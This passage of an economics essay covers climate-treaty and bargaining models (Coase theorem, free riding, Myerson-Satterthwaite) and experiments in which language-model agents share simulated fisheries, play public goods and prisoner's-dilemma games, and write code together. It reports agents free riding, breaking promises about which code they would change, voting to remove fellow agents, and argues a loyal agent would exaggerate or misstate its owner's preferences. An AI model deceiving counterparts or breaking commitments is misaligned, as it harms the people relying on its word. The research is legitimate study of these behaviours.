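Country A would spend 18 on cuts that bring it 18, so it stays out and leaves the cuts to the others. But in a treaty with only C, country B would get 9.5, less than the 10 it gets with no treaty. So B leaves too, and the total gain falls from 54 to 29. The cuts are worth as much as before, but A now knows that most of the benefit would go to others.

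In another paper, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo extended the model to any number of countries. With four or more, three countries sign if they don't know who will gain most, but only the two with the most to gain sign if they do know.

In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2003) found historical support for both sides. The political scientist Oran Young thought treaties were easier to make when countries were unsure how they would fare under them. The economist Richard Cooper studied agreements to control the spread of disease and concluded that governments cooperated only once they had settled most of the uncertainty.

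Both could be right, because they had different kinds of uncertainty in mind. Every government has a reason to wait if nobody knows whether quarantine stops cholera, but a reason to join if nobody knows which port cholera will reach next. Finus and Pintassilgo's results fit this distinction. In their model, when countries are unsure only about how much they all stand to gain, learning the answer raises the total payoff, because the same number of countries sign and they choose better-sized cuts.

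However, Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found that even news that affects every country equally can do harm. In their model, each country gains 1 by polluting and harms every country, including itself. Signatories stop polluting only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile as a group. That takes ten members if each polluter does 0.1 of harm to each country, and four if it does 0.25. The treaty doesn't grow beyond that, because any extra member could leave without causing the others to start polluting again.

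Suppose 20 countries are deciding whether to join a treaty, and the harm is equally likely to be mild or severe. If they must decide before learning which it is, they go by the average harm and six join, for an expected total gain of 15. If they learn first, ten join when the harm is mild and four when it is severe. The expected total gain is then only 13, because the larger treaty forms when cuts are worth less. Kolstad and Ulph found that learning lowered the total payoff for most of the values they tried.

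### Compensation and caution

In the example with three countries, C could pay A to stay in the treaty and still come out ahead. C gets 36 if everyone signs and would get 22.5 outside the treaty. If C pays 11.5 to A and 1 to B, each country gets 1 more than it would by leaving. Countries that sign in ignorance have no such surplus to share, since each would do just as well outside.

So the harm from learning may come mostly from a lack of compensation. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with transfers of this kind and ten or more countries, the total payoff is higher if countries learn before signing who gains. In *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, Dellink and Finus (2012) use a more detailed climate model with very different world regions and allow transfers between them. They also reach much more positive conclusions about learning.

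Compensation also has limits. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, finds that when countries can pay each other, it makes little difference whether they negotiate before or after learning. How they respond to a country that leaves matters more. A treaty that includes everyone can hold if the others would then go back to acting in their own interests, but if they would keep cooperating, a treaty among four or more countries fails because the gain from free riding is too large. Kolstad adds a political difficulty. If poor countries gain most from cuts that rich countries make, compensation would mean that the poor pay the rich.

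The case against learning also assumes that governments care only about average results. Under that assumption, signing before learning gave the best total result in about 87% of 500,000 simulated versions of Kolstad and Ulph's model. When governments were extremely averse to risk, the figure fell to about 2%, and learning first was best about 92% of the time. A cautious government gives more weight to the worst case, in which a treaty of four countries is enough to make stopping worthwhile. In the example with 20 countries, the treaty signed before learning would therefore shrink from six members towards four.

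These models treat emissions as a single decision, so they leave out what countries lose by waiting. A government that delays signing for ten years to get a better forecast adds ten years of emissions to the problem.

### What an AI forecaster would have to narrow

To get countries to cooperate, forecasting where a tipping point lies is more useful than forecasting exactly how bad crossing it would be. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't affect behaviour as long as players knew where the threshold was.

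How precise the forecast would have to be depends on countries' losses and costs, which nobody has worked out for the real climate. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that people begin to respond when the range is somewhere between 10% and 30% either side of the expected threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a possible range for the polar ice sheets of 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, or about 22% either side of the middle. That falls within Hurlstone's span, but the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's own experiment failed with a range of only 7% either side. The concentration has also already passed 350 parts per million, so we may have crossed the ice sheets' threshold.

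Cheaper technology could help groups cooperate as much as better forecasts could. If the expensive chips cost €0.60 instead of €1, the widest range that allows cooperation would grow from 15.8 chips to 27.3. The students facing a threshold between 140 and 160 all failed, but at the lower price they would have been playing a coordination game. The expensive chips represent technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, and AI may be able to make that technology cheaper sooner than it can locate a tipping point.

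AI has already improved weather forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Nature* in 2024, beat the European weather centre's leading system on 97% of the measures its developers checked, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Such models learn from decades of daily records. There are no such records of today's ice sheets collapsing, so a model of tipping points has to rely on simulations, traces of ancient climates and small fluctuations that may signal a coming collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that these signals can fail completely or raise false alarms, and that they tend to arrive late. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate*, predictions of tipping points are improving, but institutions lack the authority, agreed triggers and plans to act on a warning.

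An AI forecaster might help even without narrowing the range. In threshold experiments, groups do especially badly when players don't know the odds, and a system with a good record could supply odds that people believe. But every side would have to believe them, and governments can be more selective about what they accept than laboratory players, who have little reason to doubt the experimenter. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, while the European Commission called the evidence solid enough for urgent action.

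As a rough estimate, if the risk to the mackerel stock kept rising with the catch as it does between ICES's two estimates for 2027, it would go from zero to certainty over about 1.8 million tonnes. Closing Iceland's 31,000-tonne fishery would then lower the risk by less than two percentage points. If a better forecast narrowed the range to 200,000 tonnes, closing the fishery could lower the risk by about 16 points, and Iceland might think that worth doing. But the forecast would have to be about nine times as precise as today's, and the harm would have to increase sharply at the critical limit rather than gradually.

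A forecast of where the mackerel will go could have the opposite effect. If a model showed that the fish were about to leave Icelandic waters, Iceland would be in the position of country A, saving fish mainly for its neighbours, who would demand larger shares. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a formula that ties shares to where the fish are before they ask for the forecast. Without transfers, countries in Finus and Pintassilgo's model do at least as well, and often better, if they sign first and learn before they set their cuts. That order would be hard to keep to if every government had its own capable forecaster, because no government could easily prove that it hadn't already seen a forecast.

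## Whether cheap bargaining ends free riding

Krier's AI agents could plausibly remove most of the transaction costs that keep people from making deals. But in economists' models of bargaining without these costs, people still free ride by staying out of the negotiation, and still lose good deals by misstating what they want.

### Staying away from the table

The Coase theorem is about voluntary agreements, but Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that its defenders never took the word "voluntary" seriously. If people are free to refuse an agreement, they are also free to stay out of the negotiation. The paper's model therefore has two stages. Each person first decides whether to join the negotiation, and those who join then bargain at no cost and do whatever is best for them as a group. Anyone who stays out pays nothing but still enjoys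 any public good that the others buy.

Suppose a flood wall costs £1,500 and would be worth £1,000 to each of three neighbours. One neighbour alone won't buy it. Two will, at £750 each, and three would pay £500 each. The choice facing any one of them looks like this:

| Other neighbours who join | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 |
| 1 | £250 | £0 |
| 2 | £500 | £1,000 |

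This neighbour gains by joining only if exactly one of the other two joins, because otherwise this neighbour's choice doesn't affect whether the wall goes up. If the other two both join, staying out saves £500.

The three are identical, so a natural prediction is that each joins with the same probability p, at the level where joining and staying out are equally good:

2p(1 − p) × 250 + p² × 500 = p² × 1,000

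The solution is p = ½. At least two of them then turn up half the time, so they get the wall half the time, even though it is worth twice what it costs. Adding people makes the wall more valuable and less likely:

| People who would benefit | Total benefit | Chance that each one joins | Chance that they get the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | £3,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | £6,000 | 18% | 28% |
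| 10 | £10,000 | 9% | 24% |

Nobody in this example bargains badly, misunderstands the problem or breaks a promise, so an AI agent working for a selfish neighbour would make the same calculation and also choose to free ride.

AI could help the neighbours find a better equilibrium, though. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal studied a closely related game and found that it is also an equilibrium for exactly as many people to contribute as are needed. If two neighbours join and the third doesn't, neither of the two can gain by leaving, because the wall wouldn't be built without them both. A shared AI system could choose the two by lottery, and both would have a selfish reason to go along with the result. Each neighbour's expected gain would rise from £250 to £500.

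But a neighbour can switch off their agent before the draw and tell the other two, who will still buy the wall. The one who opted out gains £1,000. If two neighbours do this, the wall won't be built. So the lottery works only if nobody can opt out of it, which is the fourth step of the test in the first section.

Dixit and Olson report outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. This is a problem for optimists about AI bargaining, since agents would make transaction costs very low rather than zero. The paper ends by outlining a kind of coercion that restores efficiency.

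Better bargaining can even make free riding worse. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2023) compares two ways of paying for a public good when people can stay out. In the first, those who join each give what they like. In the second, they follow a procedure that gets the best possible result for them. The first method can produce more of the good and leave everyone better off, because more people join. Members who bargain well buy a lot of the good, which an outsider can then enjoy without paying.

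### What people did in the laboratory

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran Dixit and Olson's game with human players. The groups fell short of full efficiency, as the theory predicts, but they did better than predicted, particularly when there were more players. The theory is therefore too pessimistic about people, especially in the larger groups that matter most here.

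AI agents may not share this advantage. If the players joined partly because it seemed the decent thing to do, an agent told to get its owner the best deal might not join. Hong and Lim also let players talk before choosing whether to join, and found little evidence that talking helped them settle on the efficient outcome. Talking helped much more in Ostrom's laboratory commons experiments, where everyone was already in the group.

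### When buyers can shut others out

A defender of Coase could call the flood wall an unfair example, because the theorem requires clear property rights and people who buy a wall can't stop their neighbours from staying dry behind it. The owners of something like a private road can put up a gate, so no one should gain by staying out of the deal.

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, set out this defence and then show that it fails. Their example is an island with two houses and no electricity. A basic cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each family. A better one costs 32 and is worth 24 to each. The better cable is the right choice because it yields a total gain of 16, compared with 15 for the basic one. If the families split its cost evenly, each gains 8.

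If family A refuses to discuss it, family B can buy a cable alone and sell A a connection later, and the two will presumably split the value of that connection evenly too. B will buy the basic cable, which leaves it with 5 (20 − 25 + 10), rather than the better one, which leaves it with 4 (24 − 32 + 12). A then gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. B could threaten never to connect A, but once the cable is in the ground, carrying out that threat would mean turning down money.

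The loss here is only 1 out of 16, and the families do get electricity, but the outcome can be worse with more people. Each person who signs up improves the shared good, which makes it more attractive to wait and buy access later, so the next person costs more to recruit. In one version of the model, a founder who approaches people one at a time signs up only one of them, however many there are.

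(One of the two economists used to rent such a house. The neighbour wanted electricity and the landlord didn't want to chip in. As of 2011 they were still waiting to see what would happen.)

Better tools for making commitments may not fix this. B could bind itself in advance to charge latecomers the full value of a connection, but Ellingsen and Paltseva argue that A could likewise bind itself to pay almost nothing, and that when both sides can do this they tend to end up with no deal. A more promising idea is for A to leave a standing offer when it walks away. If A promises 1.5 towards the better cable, B gains 5.5 by buying it and A gains 10.5, so both do better than before and the island gets the right cable. Standing offers are tedious for people but very easy for software, so AI agents might well solve problems of this kind.

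Easier bargaining is most likely to end free riding when there are only two parties. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) model the contract negotiations themselves and conclude that two players reach an efficient outcome whether or not they have to take part. When three or more players are free to stay out, in some cases every equilibrium that Ellingsen and Paltseva consider credible is inefficient, because some players do better by not signing anything.

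### Two people and a bicycle

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. In most real negotiations people don't know this, and they have reasons to mislead each other.

The classic result is from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. One person owns something and another might buy it. The theorem assumes that:

- each knows what the thing is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and neither value gives a clue to the other;
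- each value could lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making;
- both care only about the money and the object, and neither minds risk;
- either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it;
- no outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure guarantees a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A seller can get a better price by overstating what the item is worth to them, and a buyer by understating it. You could pay both to be honest, but that would cost more than the trades bring in.

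The proof covers every possible procedure, including ones nobody has invented. Any negotiation can be modeled as both people telling their true values in confidence to a coordinator, who then does whatever each would have done in the negotiation. An AI mediator is such a coordinator, so the theorem applies however capable the mediator is.

Suppose a second-hand bicycle is worth between £0 and £100 to each of two people, a seller and a buyer, with every value equally likely. Even the best possible procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer values the bicycle at least £25 more than the seller does. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they split the difference. A seller who values the bicycle at £30 will then ask for £45, and a buyer who values it at £50 will offer about £42. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale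 at £40.

About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail in this way. These are the sales with the smallest gains, so only 16% of the possible gains are lost. A subsidy could make them happen, but it would have to average £16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the trades are worth on average.

The theorem also doesn't cover every case. If the seller's value is either £10 or £40, and the buyer's is either £0 or £30, a fixed price of £20 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two people can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if what they will pay depends enough on how rich they are. Neither condition is likely to matter much for a payment as small as a two-pence toll on a delivery truck.

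### Ten thousand people and a factory

The results are much worse for large groups. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much a yes would help or hurt them, and these values are independent. They prove that, under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group agrees when yes is the efficient answer falls to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

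Krier's factory example shows why. The factory could earn an extra $2 million by emitting more, and the harm to 10,000 residents comes to about $1.5 million, or $150 each on average. Suppose each resident is equally likely to suffer $50 of harm or $250. Everyone knows the deal is worth making. But residents who would suffer $250 won't agree for less, and those who would suffer $50 can claim to be among them. One claim among 10,000 has almost no effect on whether the deal goes through, so a resident risks little by exaggerating. The factory would have to pay everyone $250, or $2.5 million in all, which is more than it would gain, so it gives up.

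As with the flood wall, no single resident's claim is likely to sink the deal, so residents have less reason to avoid exaggerating.

If the factory starts with the right to emit, the residents face Dixit and Olson's problem instead. Suppose the smoke would do each resident $250 of harm, so they would all gain by paying the factory $2.1 million, or $210 each, to stop. Each share is only 0.01% of the total, and clean air reaches people who didn't pay for it, so a loyal agent serves its owner best by reporting that the owner doesn't mind smoke. Krier's agents can form a coalition in a nanosecond, but that speed doesn't solve the problem in either case, because slowness didn't cause it.

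### Which assumptions AI could relax

All these results already assume that bargaining takes no time, effort or money, so they would not change if AI made bargaining easier. To reduce free riding, AI would have to change one of the other conditions they assume.

| What the models assume | Whether AI could change it |
|---|---|
| People who stay out still benefit | Sometimes, by making it cheap to meter use and charge for it |
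| Nobody can check what a deal is worth to someone else | Partly, where there are records or sensors |
| Nobody is sure that a deal is worth making | Often, which helps two parties much more than a crowd |
| Anyone can refuse | No, since this takes a law or a prior agreement |
| No outsider adds money | No, though AI could estimate where a subsidy would do most good |

Verification looks like the best prospect. If residents could prove how much harm they would suffer, those facing $250 would do so, and the factory could assume that the rest faced $50. It would pay 5,000 people $250 and 5,000 people $50, a total of $1.5 million, and the deal would go through. Nobody would have to disclose anything, although staying silent would in effect reveal the lower figure.

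This works for harms that leave evidence, such as asthma, lost sales or a cracked wall, but it works badly for tastes. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could confirm that a hospital record mentions asthma, but not how much someone hates noise, because the only evidence of that is what the person says and does. An agent that has followed its owner for years could probably make a good guess, but it works for the owner, who has good reason to prefer an agent that exaggerates.

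Repeated dealing may discourage some of the exaggeration that proof can't rule out. Neighbours soon stop believing someone who claims to be in agony over every truck, party and leaf blower. An agent that settles hundreds of small matters a year with the same people might therefore do best to ask high prices only for what its owner really minds. That would help on Krier's street, but it depends on frequent dealing, and a city rarely decides whether to let a factory double its emissions.

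### Clubs and taxes

Krier's bargaining club asks each homeowner for the lowest payment they would accept and then makes the developer one offer at a common price. Even if nobody lies, requiring unanimity makes this expensive, because the common price must match the highest of those minimums. If the minimums are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the highest will average $75,000 among three owners and about $97,000 among 30. With 30 owners, the developer would have to pay about $2.9 million in total, although the owners' minimums add up to only about $1.5 million. A project that could pay $2 million would therefore fail, even though that would be enough to cover every owner's minimum.

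The club also has to get people to join, and a holdout does better by staying outside and negotiating last.

The tax on claimed prices deals with exaggeration more directly, but its rate has to be set carefully. Suppose owners have to sell at the price they claim, and one owner's true price is $600,000. At a rate of 1% a year, claiming $500,000 saves that owner $1,000 in tax but loses $100,000 if a developer buys. The owner gains by understating if the chance of a sale that year is below 1%, and by overstating if it is well above 1%, as long as the higher figure doesn't scare the buyer off. Owners have reason to claim their true price only when the tax rate roughly matches the chance of a sale. AI could help by estimating that chance for every street, which is tedious work that it would do well.

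But someone who really wouldn't leave their late parents' house for less than $10 million pays the same tax as a speculator who names that price as a bluff. The homeowner would be better off without the scheme, so the assumption that anyone can refuse no longer holds.

Such schemes also work because they drop that assumption. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already designed procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy. But under these procedures, some people who know their own preferences may expect to lose by taking part. Krier's tax is a procedure of this kind, and so is his rule that people who veto a project must compensate those it would have helped. Both could improve a great deal on today's planning disputes, but only by compelling people. In *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, Bierbrauer (2009) starts from the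 finding that groups can't provide public goods efficiently if everyone may opt out, and asks whether coercion is then legitimate.

A middle way is for people to agree to binding rules before they know what they will want. The theorem about the bicycle applies to people who already know this when they decide whether to take part. Someone buying a flat often accepts the rules of a residents' association, including majority votes on matters that haven't come up yet. Similarly, a club that people joined when they moved to the street, before any developer appeared, could bind them later and still have their consent. Ellingsen and Paltseva also suggest, in their second paper, that collective ownership can prevent free riding. The residents of a street might jointly own the right to build there, so that no single household could withhold it.

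Like a climate treaty, such a club may have to sign people up before they can learn from good forecasts who stands to lose. Governments are even harder to recruit, because they have no equivalent of moving to the street.

### Who gets the gains

An efficient deal can still be bad for most of the people in it. Krier's residents get paid for the smoke only if they start with the right to refuse it. If the factory starts with the right to emit, the residents suffer the same harm and get nothing, however skilled their agents are.

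These theorems also hold for Krier's poor farmer, who sells his clean water cheaply. If a truck has to pass one of two children with asthma, and one family asks £20 to put up with the fumes while the other is short of cash and would accept £2, the efficient route is past the poorer family.

Verification made the factory deal possible, but it can leave residents with a smaller share of the gains. A factory that knows the least each resident would accept can offer each of them a dollar more than that, such as $51 to one and $251 to another, and keep $490,000 of the $500,000 at stake. To get much more, residents would need to bargain as a group and keep their individual minimums from the factory.

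The quality of the agents also matters. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a week-long market among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each person had $100 to spend, and Claude agents interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and then did all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* examines, among other things, whether stronger models would gain an advantage when different agents negotiated with each other. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out.

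This happened in one office, with small stakes, but it bears on Krier's expectation that competition will protect users because they will quickly spot agents that serve them badly and switch to others. Users who can't tell that their agent negotiates badly won't know to switch. Vouchers would give everyone an agent, but someone would also have to test the agents and publish the results.

Unequal agents can also make free riding more tempting. On the island, family A gained 10 by refusing to help pay for the cable, on the assumption that it would later win half the value of a connection. If A's agent could win 70%, A would gain 14, and family B, which paid for the cable, would be left with 1. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's model of larger groups, when outsiders are better at bargaining for access, fewer people tend to join at the start, and what they build tends to be worse.

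## Whether more capable AI agents cooperate with each other

The theorems about flood walls and factories assume that everyone bargains selfishly. People often don't, which may be why the groups in Hong and Lim's laboratory game did better than the theory predicted. Since 2024, researchers have put AI agents into similar games to find out whether the agents behave more as the theory assumes or more as people do.

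### A fishery run by language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good.

The five can catch 10 tons each per month forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80 in the first month, falls to 20 and recovers to 40 in the second, and runs out in the third.

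The agents played this version and two equivalent ones, with a pasture and a river, for up to 12 months. GPT-4o did best, making the resource last the full year in 53% of runs, compared with 47% for Claude 3 Opus and 7% for GPT-4. Most of the other models never managed it, and the smallest used up everything in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues mainly blamed most models' failure to work out how greedy catches would affect the group over time. Models that were better at judging what other agents believed sustained their resource for longer. Agents also did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

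Much of this was a knowledge problem. Even a selfish agent loses by emptying a lake it needs for another nine months, so it was reasonable to expect more capable models to do better. But the agents' goals also mattered. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

### Reasoning models that free ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play the public goods game with 20 tokens for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Taking 3 tokens from another agent cost 1 token. The instructions didn't give the agents a goal.

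| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | Yes | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low setting | Yes | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, all gave less than any of the other models. People gave an average of 18.3 tokens in the experiment that the game was based on.

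o3-mini gave more at its higher reasoning settings, so reasoning doesn't always make agents selfish. But at the high setting its agents earned only about 37 tokens a round, when they could have had 40 each by contributing nothing and not rewarding or punishing anyone. Contributions always add to the group's total in this game, and rewards only move tokens around, so punishment must have destroyed the difference. These agents could not talk to each other. In Ostrom's laboratory commons, players who could fine each other but not talk also ended up worse off than players without fines.

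Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also linked reasoning to less cooperative behaviour, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in *CoopEval* (2026). CoopEval is a larger test, and its results suggest that other models have since stopped cooperating too, which has closed the gap between them and reasoning models.

### Agents told to maximise their own points

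Tewolde and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five newer models or model versions, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points.

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other gets nothing. Another was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets a $2 bonus and the other loses $2. If both name $5, each gets $5, but either could get $6 by naming $4 instead. The same incentive to undercut leads selfish players down to $2. The other two games were a three-player public goods game and a game about whether to trust someone with an investment.

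In games played only once, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, but apparently not out of kindness. In some cases it identified the best action and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". As with the confused contributor in the public goods game, better understanding may be enough to end this kind of cooperation.

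### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The researchers then added four kinds of mechanism, each of which lets selfish agents cooperate without losing by it.

With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose your partner in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate until you defect and will then defect for good. If you cooperate, you can expect 2 points a round, or 10 in total. If you defect at once, you can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 in total. In this example, cooperating gives you at least as many points as defecting if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

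With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in the last three rounds. A fuller version also shows what that partner's earlier partners did. This could matter because a player who defected may have been punishing a partner who had defected first.

The mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate, which gives each of them 2, and to defect if only one does, so that the other player can't take advantage. With this plan, delegating never earns a player less than playing for themselves.

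Contracts attach payments to actions. If a contract makes any player who defects pay the other 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the player who cooperated gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then they voted and played under the winning proposal. A single good proposal was often enough, because the other agents usually recognised and accepted it.

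### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of mechanism can sustain cooperation in any game with a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. With mediators or contracts, the players can get the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where nobody relies on a threat they would be unwilling to carry out. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also make this possible if the chance of another round is high enough. For the simpler version of reputation, they prove only that the better payoffs are possible in a Nash equilibrium.

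The proof uses a plan much like the one in the repetition example. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all go back to the bad equilibrium. The threat is believable because, once the others have gone back, nobody can do better by cooperating alone.

But the theorem doesn't rule out failure, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the proof doesn't show which equilibrium real agents will reach. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents obtained, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

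| Mechanism | Equal mix of six models | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simpler version | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation worked poorly in both versions, and the extra information in the fuller version seems to have hurt more than it helped. The agents punished partners who had just defected but didn't reward cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

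The last column shows the calculated effect of users repeatedly switching to whichever models earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching drives out generous or erratic models such as GPT-4o, and most of the little cooperation there was disappears. With a mechanism, the switching drives out models that fail to use the mechanism. In the games with mediators, for example, GPT-4o often didn't delegate and obtained only 24% of the possible gain, while both versions of Gemini obtained more than 85%. So competition between AI agents could strengthen or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules. The researchers couldn't run this calculation for reputation because partners changed every round.

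### Free enforcement

The rise from 7% to 80% looks encouraging for Krier's bargaining agents, but the experimenters provided free and fully reliable enforcement, mediation and records, which are often the hardest things to get outside a laboratory. Their software collected every payment due under a contract, the mediator always followed its published plan, and the records of past behaviour were always true. No agent could refuse to pay, disappear, or dispute whether it had defected.

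The groups also had only two or three players. Free riders who stay out of an agreement are a much bigger problem in larger groups, as in Dixit and Olson's model. And contracts work only if the players can pay each other in something they all value.

Repetition needs less outside help, since the players punish each other by ceasing to cooperate. This makes it more relevant to governments, which have no court above them. In a shared fishery, though, the punishment is hard to aim at one country. If Norway overfishes to punish Iceland, it also harms the Faroe Islands.

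Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested something that needs no enforcement at all. They told agents how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The idea is that if your partner will probably do whatever you do, you are really choosing between 2 points each and 1 point each. Suppose the chance that your partner would follow you in changing your choice is b. If you are both cooperating and you switch to defecting, you can expect

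b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

which is less than the 2 points you already have if b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because your choice doesn't cause your partner's.

Most of the nine models accepted it. Without a similarity score, all of them except GPT-4o again defected nearly every time. With one, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated from 80% up, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. When the researchers calculated real scores from the models' answers to questions about morality or personality, pairs of agents obtained about 72% of the possible gain, slightly more than with mediators in CoopEval.

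This kind of cooperation may not last. Some models cooperated even when they knew that the score came from random coin tosses, so a cheat could exploit them with a made-up score. A more careful agent would check where the score came from. Similarity also increased cooperation much less in the public goods game, which had more than two players.

### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom's irrigators and fishers mostly wrote their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave AI agents the same power in a version of the simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each starves if it can't get 7 units of fish a round from its catch or its savings. After fishing, they discuss what to do and propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the agents what it would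 do. If a majority votes for a proposal, it takes effect automatically and stays in force.

Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without the power to make laws, in three lakes. The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5% | 5% |
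| Too few to feed all five by the end | 0% | 2.5% |

In the lake with plenty of fish, the laws seem to have saved 9 more communities out of 40. After correcting for the six comparisons of this kind that Rehm made, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), though it would be fairly convincing on its own.

The second lake is the most informative about cooperation. It held enough fish for everyone if the agents saved some in the early rounds, yet being able to pass laws made no difference to how many communities survived intact. In the third lake, not everybody would gain from joint action. Catches alone couldn't feed everyone by the end, so someone had to leave or starve unless the group had built up savings.

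Across the three lakes, about a sixth of the laws the agents proposed would have removed an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of these passed. The agents' willingness to remove a colleague depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In a separate test, Rehm put one such law to the vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and 55% when the removal would come later and the preview showed no one being removed.

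Two other changes each raised the rate of survival without starvation in the third lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start, and nearly all the communities that succeeded kept all five agents. The other was letting the agents reason for longer, but every community that succeeded did so by removing members.

### Poor teamwork

Agents can also fail to cooperate when their goals don't conflict. In *CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same software. Programmers had already written code that combined the features, so the two jobs were compatible, and the agents could message each other at any time. Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that did both jobs.

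The agents' messages were often vague or came too late. Agents also broke promises about which parts of the code they would change, and misjudged what their partner was doing. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. No agent gained from these failures, so they were miscoordination rather than free riding, and greater capability ought to reduce them.

The problem persists in newer models. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses harder tasks, in which two requests call for different changes to the same lines of code but a careful programmer can satisfy both.

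| How Claude Opus 4.8 worked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% |

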